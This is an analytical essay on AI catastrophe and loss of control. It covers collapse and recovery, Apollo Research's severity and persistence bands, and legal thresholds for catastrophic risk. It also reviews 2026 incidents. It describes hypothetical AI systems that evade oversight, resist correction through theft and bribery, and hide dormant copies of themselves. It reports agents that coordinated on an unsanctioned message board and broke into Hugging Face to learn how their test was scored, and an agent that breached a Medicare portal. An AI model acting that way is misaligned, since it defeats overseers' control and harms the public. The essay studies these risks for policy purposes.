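Davies is more worried about the lack of outside help. Drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, he notes that neighbours have often restored a fallen society, as the Arabs did in the Middle East and Iran after the crisis of the sixth century. Industrialisation also goes faster with help. Jehn reports that China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, using technology from countries that had already industrialised. After a global collapse, there might be no such countries. Davies concludes that today's connected world is less likely to collapse than isolated civilisations were, but would be unlikely to recover if it did. The second claim seems too strong. Rodriguez argues that it is very hard to think of a catastrophe that would damage every region equally, so the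 less damaged regions could help the others recover.

A second disaster could also strike before survivors recover from the first. *Extinction of the human species* gives the example of a world so weakened by nuclear war that it lacks the resources to deflect an asteroid. The risk grows with the length of the recovery. The same review cites an estimate that natural hazards have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any given year, or less than 0.6% over 5,000 years. That estimate is based on our ancestors' long record of survival and may not apply to a world that depends on fragile modern systems. Human-made hazards could be much worse. If survivors faced a 0.1% yearly chance of a fatal second disaster, they would have a 95% chance of surviving a 50-year recovery but less than a 1% chance of surviving one of 5,000 years. The yearly chance would probably fall if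 survivors lost the technology to cause such disasters, unless old weapons or pathogens outlasted the people who guarded them.

Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on collapse and recovery, commented on A Happier World's video script that extinction following a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though he doesn't rule out either. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. Most of the evidence above doesn't address this, because it uses population or technology as a proxy for recovery. A rebuilt world could match ours on both and still be a brutal dictatorship, in which case people would not have regained a comparably good future.

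### When the cause is still active

In most of these historical examples, the cause eventually went away. Volcanic dust settles, epidemics die down, and a bomb explodes only once. But an AI system that had escaped human control might still be running while people tried to rebuild. *Extinction of the human species* says a highly capable system might treat human oversight as an obstacle, and might change the environment on a large scale out of indifference to whether people survive. If survivors restarted power stations, the electricity could help the system as much as it helped them.

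This would undermine two parts of Rodriguez's reasoning. Survivors can live off leftover supplies only if nothing takes or destroys them. Her argument from scattered groups works only if the groups' fates are mostly independent, but a single system that could reach all of them would make their fates depend on the same decisions. So her low estimates of extinction risk shouldn't carry over to this situation.

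The closest historical parallel is probably the colonisation of the Americas, because the Europeans stayed, and Indigenous societies had to rebuild after the epidemics while a more powerful group was taking their land. The parallel is loose, since colonists were humans who needed food and often wanted trade or labour.

Past collapses are a better guide to other AI disasters. A pathogen designed with AI would spread and die out much as other pathogens do. The main difference is that the AI would still exist afterwards, so somebody could use it to design another. An uncontrolled AI might also depend on power stations and chip factories that people maintain. If the collapse shut those down, the AI would stop too, and the survivors would be in a situation similar to Rodriguez's cases.

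### Duration, persistence and irrecoverability in the four cases

| Case | How long the harm goes on | How hard the process is to stop | Can humanity recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: regional power cut | Three weeks, plus the economic aftermath | Fairly easy, once engineers find the fault | Yes |
| B: pandemic | Up to twenty years | Hard while the disease is spreading | Yes |
| C: takeover, no deaths | For ever | Impossible | No |
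| D: extinction | For ever, if lost generations count | Depends on the cause | No |

In Case A, the harm to the region would end soon. Case B's twenty-year recovery is fast compared with the two centuries Europe needed after the Black Death, but Case B kills a much smaller share of the population. If the population grew 1% a year, it would make up a 5% loss in about five years. The economy and the health system might well take longer, and a second engineered pandemic during the recovery would be a serious danger.

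Cases C and D are both irrecoverable, but Case C is irrecoverable only because the rule never ends. The people, their cities and their knowledge are all intact, and they could begin to govern themselves again almost at once if it did. In Case D, nothing would need to continue after the last death to keep the loss permanent.

Case C is described as permanent, but nobody living through it could be sure of that. In the earlier example, people start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a regime can't fall and a 90% chance that it has a 1% chance of falling each year. After a century of unbroken rule, they should raise that 10% to only about 23%. A real takeover could therefore look like Case C for generations and still eventually end.

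## Plotting AI failures on two axes

How many people a harm hurts and how hard it is to stop are separate questions, so a graph with two axes seems a natural way to show both. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, includes such a graph for loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. One axis is severity, or how many people an event affects and how badly, and the other is persistence.

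The graph was meant to help governments tell small failures from enormous ones. According to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, AI companies' safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. An official who hears that a company has lost control of a model has to decide whether the company can handle it alone or whether to start disconnecting data centres.

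### Two definitions of losing control

Stix and colleagues began by comparing definitions and found that two from long international consultations differed. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, covers any loss of people's ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The 2025 International AI Safety Report required AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Read literally, the first definition covers a coding agent that wipes a database after its user told it to change nothing, but the second doesn't, because the user can easily regain control.

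Stix and colleagues argue against reading the Code so literally. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and systemic risks must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A single deleted database meets neither condition, so their argument seems right.

The 2025 Safety Report was unclear on a different point: whether people had lost control if they could regain it only at enormous cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* settles this by counting scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" as loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older wording, which refers to having no clear path to regaining control, and explicitly includes cases where people cede control passively.

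An AI system that nobody could shut down would meet the Safety Report's definition even if it did no damage, because deaths and money aren't part of the definition. Stix and colleagues instead grade how much harm follows when people lose control.

### From 130 works to 12 prices

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 academic papers, think-tank reports and government publications. They looked for scenarios, meaning passages that explained in causal detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome, and kept the 40 that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. The definitions came from the Code, the 2025 Safety Report, the first Singapore Consensus and a US Senate bill. They then narrowed the 40 scenarios to the 12 whose outcomes they could put a dollar figure on.

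Stix and colleagues took some of the prices from existing estimates and roughly calculated others. For a blackout scenario, they assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the United States would go unmet for three months, then multiplied the missing electricity by $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. For all four extinction scenarios, they used $543.5 trillion. This is the average of the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and a $600 trillion estimate by the legal scholar Richard Posner, which values each life at $50,000.

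They then turned each price into a score with this formula:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points, and each doubling adds about 2. The prices below are from the Playbook, and the scores follow from the formula:

| Scenario | Price | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI steals money and uses it to avoid correction | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
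| Email assistant makes Americans more anxious | $6.3 billion | 66 | Bounded |
| Blackouts in the EU and the United States | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| Conflict between the United States and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| Security software paralyses the United States | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| Pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| Shutdown of an automated production network | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
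| Pandemic that kills 25% to 35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

The Playbook's figures contain two errors. A footnote gives the cost of the cheapest scenario as $30 billion, but the lowest cost in the Playbook's list is $3 billion. The Playbook also gives the lower estimate for the blackouts as $0.82 billion, but the average is correct only if that estimate is $820 billion.

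### The three bands

The lowest band, Deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. Its upper boundary comes from a 2011 national risk assessment led by the US Department of Homeland Security, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The boundary scores 62 because the logarithm of 1.4 billion (9.146) is about 62% of the logarithm of 5.5 × 10^14 (14.740).

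Bounded loss of control covers events that do great damage and are hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control covers events that are maximally severe and permanent. Of the 12 scenarios, none is a Deviation, eight are Bounded and four are Strict.

Stix and colleagues infer from the empty bottom band that people don't use "loss of control" for events below the threshold, and therefore that the term doesn't cover the failures AI systems had caused by then. This inference seems weak because they chose works about the implications of future AI progress, whose authors had little reason to describe small failures. They also had to drop 28 of the 40 scenarios because they couldn't price them, and half of the remaining 12 come from two works. They also conclude that scholars mostly discuss Bounded loss of control, but eight scenarios out of 12 is thin evidence for that. They acknowledge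 that the sample may be skewed in the other direction, since extinction is unusually easy to price.

Stix and colleagues had to make many assumptions even for the 12 "concrete" scenarios. One describes biological weapons "throwing the world into chaos", and they estimated its cost as that of another Covid-19. Another describes a virus from which "a significant number of people could die", and they assumed a death rate at the low end of the Black Death's in Europe, which would mean 2 to 2.8 billion deaths worldwide. The second cost estimate is more than eight times the first, mostly because of how they interpreted two vague phrases, but the scenarios are only six points apart on the graph.

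### Where the four cases land

Case A, the regional power cut, costs $60 billion and scores 73. Case B, the pandemic, costs $50 trillion and scores 93. Both are Bounded. Case D is extinction, which the Playbook prices at $543.5 trillion, so it scores 100 and is Strict. Case C, the takeover in which nobody dies, involves no obvious financial loss. The formula can't score a loss of zero, because zero has no logarithm.

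Case B kills 200,000 times as many people as Case A but scores only 20 points more. The scale is even more compressed at the top, where a disaster that did half as much harm as extinction would score 98. Like a death count, the score barely distinguishes an enormous disaster from the end of humanity.

Case A is also Bounded only because of its economic loss. At $50,000 a life, the value Stix and colleagues used for the larger pandemic, its 2,000 deaths come to $100 million, well under the $1.4 billion boundary. An AI system that killed 2,000 people and did no other damage would then belong in the band for "some harm or inconvenience". Reaching the next band would take 28,000 deaths at that value, or 140 at the $10 million a life that US agencies often use.

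### One number on both axes

The more serious problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so each scenario's two scores are identical and all the points fall on a diagonal line. Case A, for example, scores 73 for persistence even though engineers could stop the harm fairly easily once they found the fault.

The scenario about stolen money shows that monetary cost can be a poor measure of persistence. An AI system hacks into other computers, runs copies of itself there and steals billions of dollars. It uses the money to bribe people into approving its changes to software, and it empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it. This sounds very hard to interrupt, but the scenario has the lowest persistence score of the 12 because Stix and colleagues counted only the money stolen.

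They give two reasons for using one estimate twice. The scenarios rarely say in detail how hard the AI would be to stop, so there was little to base a second estimate on. They also cite research on blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises as evidence that longer disasters tend to do more damage. They think the two measures are nearly equivalent for the scenarios on the graph, though not in every case.

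The cited research mostly compares events of the same type. A two-week blackout does more damage than a two-day one, but we can't infer from this whether a two-week blackout does more damage than a two-day war. The argument also has a gap, because a harm that is easy to stop may last for years if nobody notices it or cares enough to stop it.

In two of the estimates, Stix and colleagues left out most of the duration. The email assistant makes people more anxious over several years, but they counted only one year of extra medical costs. The shutdown of the production network leads to "decades of economic dislocation", but they priced it at 15% of one year's world output, based on the first three years of the Great Depression. They call that estimate extremely conservative. Leaving out the later years also undermines their reason for using cost to measure persistence, which was that a longer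 harm would cost more.

Researchers who have used the bands since then disagree about what they measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes Deviation as low on both axes, Bounded as high in severity but low in persistence, and Strict as high on both. This is a sensible way to use two axes, but it doesn't match the graph, where the Bounded pandemic that kills over a quarter of humanity scores 96 for persistence as well as severity. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what Stix and colleagues plotted, because it treats the three bands as steps in severity alone and discusses time as a separate dimension.

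### Grading persistence without money

A more direct approach is to look at what keeps the harm going. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) builds on the Playbook but first sorts scenarios by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. He then divides the extremely costly ones into accidental and adversarial. In an accidental case, several AI systems might interact too fast for people to oversee them, and the harm ends when someone disconnects them from each other. An adversarial system adapts to people's attempts to stop it. It might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices and start again once people relax their precautions.

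Gruetzemacher grades severity separately, in three classes, so an incident can be very damaging and still be easy to stop. His framework shows another way that cost can mislead. For the worst incidents, he thinks governments may have to shut down power supplies and factories, which would itself do catastrophic damage. A drastic shutdown might end an incident in days and still cost more than a slower response, so the high cost would reflect a fast response rather than a long incident.

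Persistence also depends on preparation. Gruetzemacher argues that human-controlled physical shutdown switches for energy infrastructure could turn some scenarios from impossible to stop into extremely costly to stop. The same AI system might therefore be unstoppable in one country but not in another.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses warning levels from 0 to 5 rather than money. At level 1, researchers have seen worrying behaviour only in experiments. At level 3, there have been several incidents with a consistent pattern in systems in use, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. Bollinger and colleagues compare these levels with Apollo Research's bands, but the lower levels mainly grade how much evidence there is of a problem. The scale could help an official decide when to worry, but it wouldn't distinguish Case C from Case D, since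 both would be level 5.

### The line at the top

Stix and colleagues use existential catastrophe as the boundary between Bounded and Strict loss of control. They found no numerical definition of it, so the line they drew on the graph is illustrative. They say none of their boundaries is exact, and Apollo Research calls the bands approximate in its summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025).

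That is a reasonable defence against complaints that the line should be a few points higher or lower, but it doesn't address the deeper difficulty that enough recoverable damage can cost as much as extinction. The Playbook prices extinction at less than five years of world output, which is about $111 trillion a year. If the shutdown of the production network reduced output by 15% for 33 years, the total loss would be about $550 trillion, ignoring growth and any discount for later years. The shutdown would score 100, although everyone might still be alive and the economy could recover.

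The price put on extinction is so low because it covers only the world's present wealth or a fixed sum for lost lives, and leaves out the future generations that Bostrom's grid includes.

A different problem is that Stix and colleagues give two verbal definitions of the top band, Strict loss of control. In their main text, they describe it as maximally severe and permanent, with extinction as an example, but in their summary they narrow it to events that end in extinction. But they define existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and their example is a nuclear winter that causes a prolonged agricultural collapse. Rodriguez judged extinction very unlikely even after a severe nuclear winter, so this example fits the wider definition much better than the narrower one.

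They also change what permanence refers to. They first compare persistence to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, and say it doesn't include standing the fallen ones back up. But the top band, Strict, refers to irrecoverability, meaning that no later action would allow society to recover. A war that ended in a day but left the world permanently ruined would be low in persistence in the first sense and Strict in the second.

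### The missing takeover

Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of the Playbook because it was too uncertain for their method. It still appears on the graph, but only where humanity goes extinct, because two of the four extinction scenarios come from works about disempowerment. One work is by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never determine its own future, and thinks extinction is its most likely form. The other is by Joseph Carlsmith, who describes extinction as one route to disempowerment.

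Case C meets Dung's definition and seems to meet the Playbook's description of existential catastrophe as the point where humanity absolutely loses control over its future. But Stix and colleagues would have removed it at the last filter, along with the 28 scenarios they couldn't price. Without Case C on the graph, a reader could easily conclude that loss of control is permanent only if it kills everybody.

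They suggest measuring severity by health or wellbeing instead of money. The health measure would give each affected person a number between 0 and 1 according to how much their health has suffered. Either measure would probably improve the grading of Cases A and B, since the grades would no longer depend on a dollar value for each life. Neither would help much with Case C, where people are healthy and comfortable, and neither measures persistence. The rubric that Saeri and colleagues used at least has a column for democratic norms. Stix and colleagues list two of these gaps as questions for future research: how to treat scenarios in which severity and persistence diverge, and how to quantify disempowerment when people survive.

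Part of the difficulty may be that the Playbook doesn't define control. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) drops the bands and defines loss of control as humans no longer having control over an AI system and its impacts, but it doesn't define "control" either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the Playbook and much of the other literature for this omission. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can have control at one level and lack it at another.

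On this definition, the people in Case C still have a good deal of control, since they can plan a career or a holiday and expect to succeed. But they have lost the ability to choose how they are ruled and to pursue any larger goal that their rulers won't allow. The definition describes this loss without assigning it a value, but we can't use it to judge whether the loss is worse than the 400 million deaths in Case B.

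## Where regional disruption ends and global catastrophe begins

Case B is easier to place than Case C because most published definitions of catastrophe are based on deaths or financial losses, though their thresholds vary widely. Under California law, an AI risk can be catastrophic if it threatens to kill or seriously injure 51 people, while some academics use the word only for events that kill more than 800 million.

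### The published lines

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Its text, archived in AGORA's public collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the number of people at 100, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.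 Legislators later halved that number but kept the $1 billion threshold.

New York has copied these figures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it wasn't specific enough, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's law. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

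The EU's AI Act sets one low threshold and one vague one. Under *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions, a "serious incident" can be a single death, serious harm to one person's health, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition of "systemic risk" requires an impact on the market but doesn't give a figure for it. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives examples such as major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, also without saying how large they must be.

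OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety policy, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how it meets legal requirements, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The *Preparedness Framework* threshold is at least 40 times higher for deaths and at least 200 times higher for economic losses.

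The other two leading developers set their thresholds mainly by what a model can do. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of catastrophe. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing "catastrophic risks", has thresholds such as a model's ability to help produce novel chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists capabilities that could lead to "severe harm" but does not quantify "severe".

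The remaining thresholds apply to the whole world. A 2022 US statute, 6 U.S.C. 821, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not be a global catastrophe, that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion would be, and that anything in between is unclear. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues) sets the threshold at the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population, or a comparable impact. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp and colleagues, 2022) uses "global decimation" for a loss of 10% of the population and "global catastrophic risk" for a loss of 25%, in both cases together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

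| Source of the line | Term | People | Money | Time or reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | 1 death or serious harm to health | No figure | "Irreversible", for infrastructure only |
| California and New York | Catastrophic risk | Over 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | None |
| OpenAI, legal compliance | Systemic risk | Over 50 dead | $1 billion | None |
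| OpenAI, own policy | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | None in the definition |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure | None in the definition |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic risk | By model capability | By model capability | By model capability |
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm | By model capability | By model capability | By model capability |
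| US federal statute | Global catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure | None |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | Global catastrophe | Not at 10,000 deaths, yes at 10 million | Not at $10 billion, yes at $10 trillion | None |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Global catastrophic risk | About 10% of humanity dead | A comparable impact | None |
| Kemp and colleagues | Global decimation risk | 10% of humanity dead | No figure | Deaths within years or decades |
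| Kemp and colleagues | Global catastrophic risk | 25% of humanity dead | No figure | Deaths within years or decades |

Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 million deaths is 200,000 times California's threshold of 50 casualties, and a threshold of a tenth of humanity is more than 16 million times California's. Bostrom and Cirkovic's financial threshold is only 10,000 times California's, because California equates one casualty with $20 million, while they equate one death with $1 million. OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" suggest something like $100 million per casualty, so a purely financial disaster has to be very large before OpenAI counts it as severe.

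### Why the legal lines are so low

Raman and colleagues argue that thresholds should prevent severe harm, not just trigger a response to it. A regulator who could act only after 10 million deaths would be too late to do much good. The researchers want a margin of safety because estimates of AI risk are so uncertain, and they prefer good thresholds now to perfect ones later.

Legal thresholds can also be lower than academic ones because crossing them has milder consequences than the word "catastrophic" suggests. California requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, assess their models for them and report certain incidents, so if legislators set the threshold too low, companies do some unnecessary paperwork. Academics use their thresholds to decide what to study, and a threshold of 50 casualties would include train crashes in a book on global catastrophes.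 State laws also need lower thresholds because state populations are small. California has about 39 million people, and a tenth of humanity is more than 20 times that, so a state law with that academic threshold would never apply to harm within the state.

Reporting duties apply to even smaller harms. In California, a "critical safety incident" can be a single injury caused by a loss of control of a frontier model. The developer has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours in ordinary cases.

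Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within fifteen. This order makes more sense as a ranking of urgency than of harm done, because a breach that injures nobody comes before a death. An attacker who has got into one system may be on the way to the next, while the harm from a death usually won't spread. The Code also calls for companies to look for patterns in "near misses", which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

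A low threshold can still miss a large harm. Both state laws require the damage to come from a single incident, so ten separate thefts of $200 million would not count as a catastrophe, even though the losses would total $2 billion. Raman and colleagues are more worried about harms that build up without any incident, such as discrimination or job losses from many AI systems in important roles. They widened their definition of intolerable risk to include cascading and simultaneous failures after workshop participants raised this concern.

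### The missing clock

The legal definitions set no minimum duration for a harm. In California, a $1 billion loss counts the same whether the owners recover in a month or never. The only time limit in the table, from Kemp and colleagues, concerns how quickly people die, not how long survivors suffer.

Thresholds that take time into account mostly depend on whether the harm could be undone. The EU's Code lists six features that contribute to a risk being systemic, one of which is that the changes would be permanent or would take extraordinary effort, time or resources to put right. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must meet five criteria for OpenAI to track it, the last of which is that the danger is immediate or irreversible. A sudden disaster from which people would fully recover would therefore meet this last criterion.

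Leaving duration out is partly sensible, because an official has to classify an event while it is happening. On the second day of a power cut, nobody may know whether it will last a week or a year. The EU's two-day deadline for reporting "irreversible" disruptions has this problem. A company that waits to find out whether the damage is permanent will miss the deadline, so the only safe policy is to report every serious disruption as possibly permanent.

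### How a regional failure becomes global

The death toll doesn't determine whether a disaster is global. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people, exceeding Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper figure, but it happened in one country. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and closing shops on several continents. The outage was global but far from a catastrophe, and it shows how quickly a failure can spread when many organisations depend on the same software.

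Suppose that ten regions each use different software to run their power grids, and that each program has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten grids fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten regions instead use the same AI model, with the same 1% chance of a fault that would bring down every grid, the chance that they all fail is 1%. The expected number of failed grids is 0.1 a year in both cases, but in the second case the grids fail together, and no region has working neighbours to send help.

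Failures can also spread between regions. Let *R* be the average number of further regions that each failing region brings down. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first region, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *R*). That is two regions when *R* is 0.5, five when it is 0.8, and ten when it is 0.9. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum is infinite, and the failure may spread until no regions are left. Small changes in how tightly regions depend on each other therefore matter most when *R* is close to 1.

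Regional disruption can spread through supply chains. Floods in Thailand in 2011 caused a worldwide shortage of hard drives because the country made around 40% of them. The Institute for Security and Technology warns of a similar risk in software supply chains, where AI coding tools may add a compromised component to many organisations' programs at once. Disruption spreads faster through finance. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, banks elsewhere stopped lending to each other within days, partly because nobody knew who else was exposed. A fall in share prices can also do damage by cutting off credit, although the lost share value itself would not count under New York's law. Infectious diseases can spread between regions without any shared technology, because travellers carry them.

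The main protections against a regional failure spreading are separation, variety and time. In August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread within minutes to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and stopped where automatic equipment disconnected parts of the grid from the rest. But separation also limits how much help a region can get from outside. Texas has few connections to neighbouring grids, so when a winter storm knocked out power stations there in February 2021, the failure didn't spread to other states, but Texas could import very little electricity. More than 200 people died.

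Time to respond may be the protection that AI weakens most. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, and computers that had been switched off until then were unaffected. Under the EU's Code, one sign of systemic risk is that harm could arrive faster than people can respond. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about AI systems that act faster than their operators.

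### Grading the power cut and the pandemic

Case A, the regional power cut, kills 2,000 people and costs $60 billion. It easily counts as a serious incident in the EU, but it may not be a catastrophe under California law, even though its death toll is 40 times the state's threshold. To qualify, the grid software would have to be a frontier model and do one of the three things on the law's list. Software that disconnects the wrong lines because of a fault hasn't helped anyone build a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and the accident would be hard to classify as murder. California's definition therefore excludes some large accidents because of how they happen.

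Case A's 2,000 deaths just about meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but its $60 billion cost does not. Under Bostrom and Cirkovic's standard, that many deaths are too few for a global catastrophe, and it is unclear whether the cost would qualify. The case is best described as regional, since the harm stays in one place and the rest of the world can help.

The failure might not stay regional if forty countries used the same grid software. The fault appears only under heavy load, so the first failure might come on a hot afternoon in Japan. Operators in Europe would have several hours to switch to manual control before their demand peaked, and countries in the southern hemisphere, where it was winter, might have months. That would be enough time if the first operators found the cause quickly and told the others. If the fault depended on a date rather than load, all forty grids could fail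 at once.

Case B, the pandemic, exceeds every absolute threshold in the table. Its 400 million deaths are 40 times Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper figure, and its $50 trillion cost is five times their upper figure for economic loss. It also fits California's list if a frontier model gave expert-level help to the person who started it. But it kills only 5% of humanity, which is half of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' threshold and a fifth of Kemp and colleagues' threshold for a global catastrophe. An assessor could still call its other effects "comparable" to a tenth of humanity dying, although Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' phrase gives little guidance on how to make that comparison.

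It seems more natural to call Case B a global catastrophe. The 10% line would also exclude the Spanish flu, which killed perhaps 3% to 6% of the people then alive. A percentage does adjust for population, which allows a fair comparison between a medieval plague and a modern one. But the difference between 9% and 10% matters very little to anyone deciding how to respond to a pandemic.

### Three incidents in 2026

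The outcomes in Case A and Case B are given. Real incidents are harder to grade because what happened may be a poor guide to what could have happened, and because AI may have been only one of several causes.

In July 2026, some AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

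A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record (*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, November 2026). Binance's investigators described months of preparation, during which the thieves hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, November 2026) that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element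 in the theft; none of the other steps needed AI.

Binance is clearly the largest of the three by harm done, and the only one known to have caused more than $1 billion in losses. It would fall in the Playbook's Bounded band. Its losses are still below $10 billion, a level of damage that Bostrom and Cirkovic say does not make a disaster global. Theft also differs from destruction of equal value because the money still exists and investigators may recover some of it.

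If we rank the incidents by the harm they could have caused, the order could easily be reversed. Potential harm is easy to exaggerate, so it helps to keep the system and its access as they were and change only one thing. If the agents at Hugging Face had tried to do damage instead of finding out how OpenAI scored them, they might have tampered with models that many other organisations use, and a break-in at one company could have affected thousands. In the Medicare case, if the agent had published people's health records, nobody could have made them secret again. Both changes are modest, since neither gives the agents any ability they lacked.

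The Binance theft was probably closer to its worst case than the other two incidents were, because the thieves already wanted as much money as they could take and had prepared for months. Still, they might have stolen more, and a failure of the exchange might have spread to other firms.

The incidents also differ in the part AI played. AI agents broke into Hugging Face and Medicare without any person telling them to. People still made the attack on Hugging Face possible. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. At Binance, people planned and carried out the theft, and the AI tool was a weakness they exploited. One test is what would have happened without the AI. There would have been no attack on Hugging Face without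 agents, whereas the Binance thieves might have found another way in. Segal's account doesn't settle whether they could have, because the only new step in the theft may also have been the one that made it possible.

Legal definitions differ on how an AI system must be involved in the harm. California requires a model to "materially contribute" to it and, for a theft, to act without meaningful human oversight. The Binance incident is the one whose losses exceed California's threshold, but it is also the least likely to meet these other requirements, so the state's definition probably excludes it. The EU's definition of a serious incident might include it, because that definition covers harm to which an AI system leads "directly or indirectly".

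The Hugging Face incident caused no injuries and no known loss above $1 billion, so California would count it as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count. The EU's Code fits the incident better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is hurt.

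Under any of these schemes, the regulator would have learned of the Medicare breach sooner than Australia's government did. The warning came roughly three months after the breach, about 30 times as long as New York's limit allows. Such a delay matters even when the direct effects are minor, because the same failure could happen again somewhere more important in the meantime.

### Warning levels and emergency plans

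Since potential harm matters so much, one could grade incidents as warnings. The Institute for Security and Technology designed its levels for loss of control with this in mind, borrowing from Britain's terrorism threat levels and the US scheme for grading cyber incidents. It tracks seven indicators, including deception, resistance to being shut down, and acquiring resources without permission. The levels depend on where these appear and how often:

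| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 Baseline | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 Low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 High | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two indicators in the same system |
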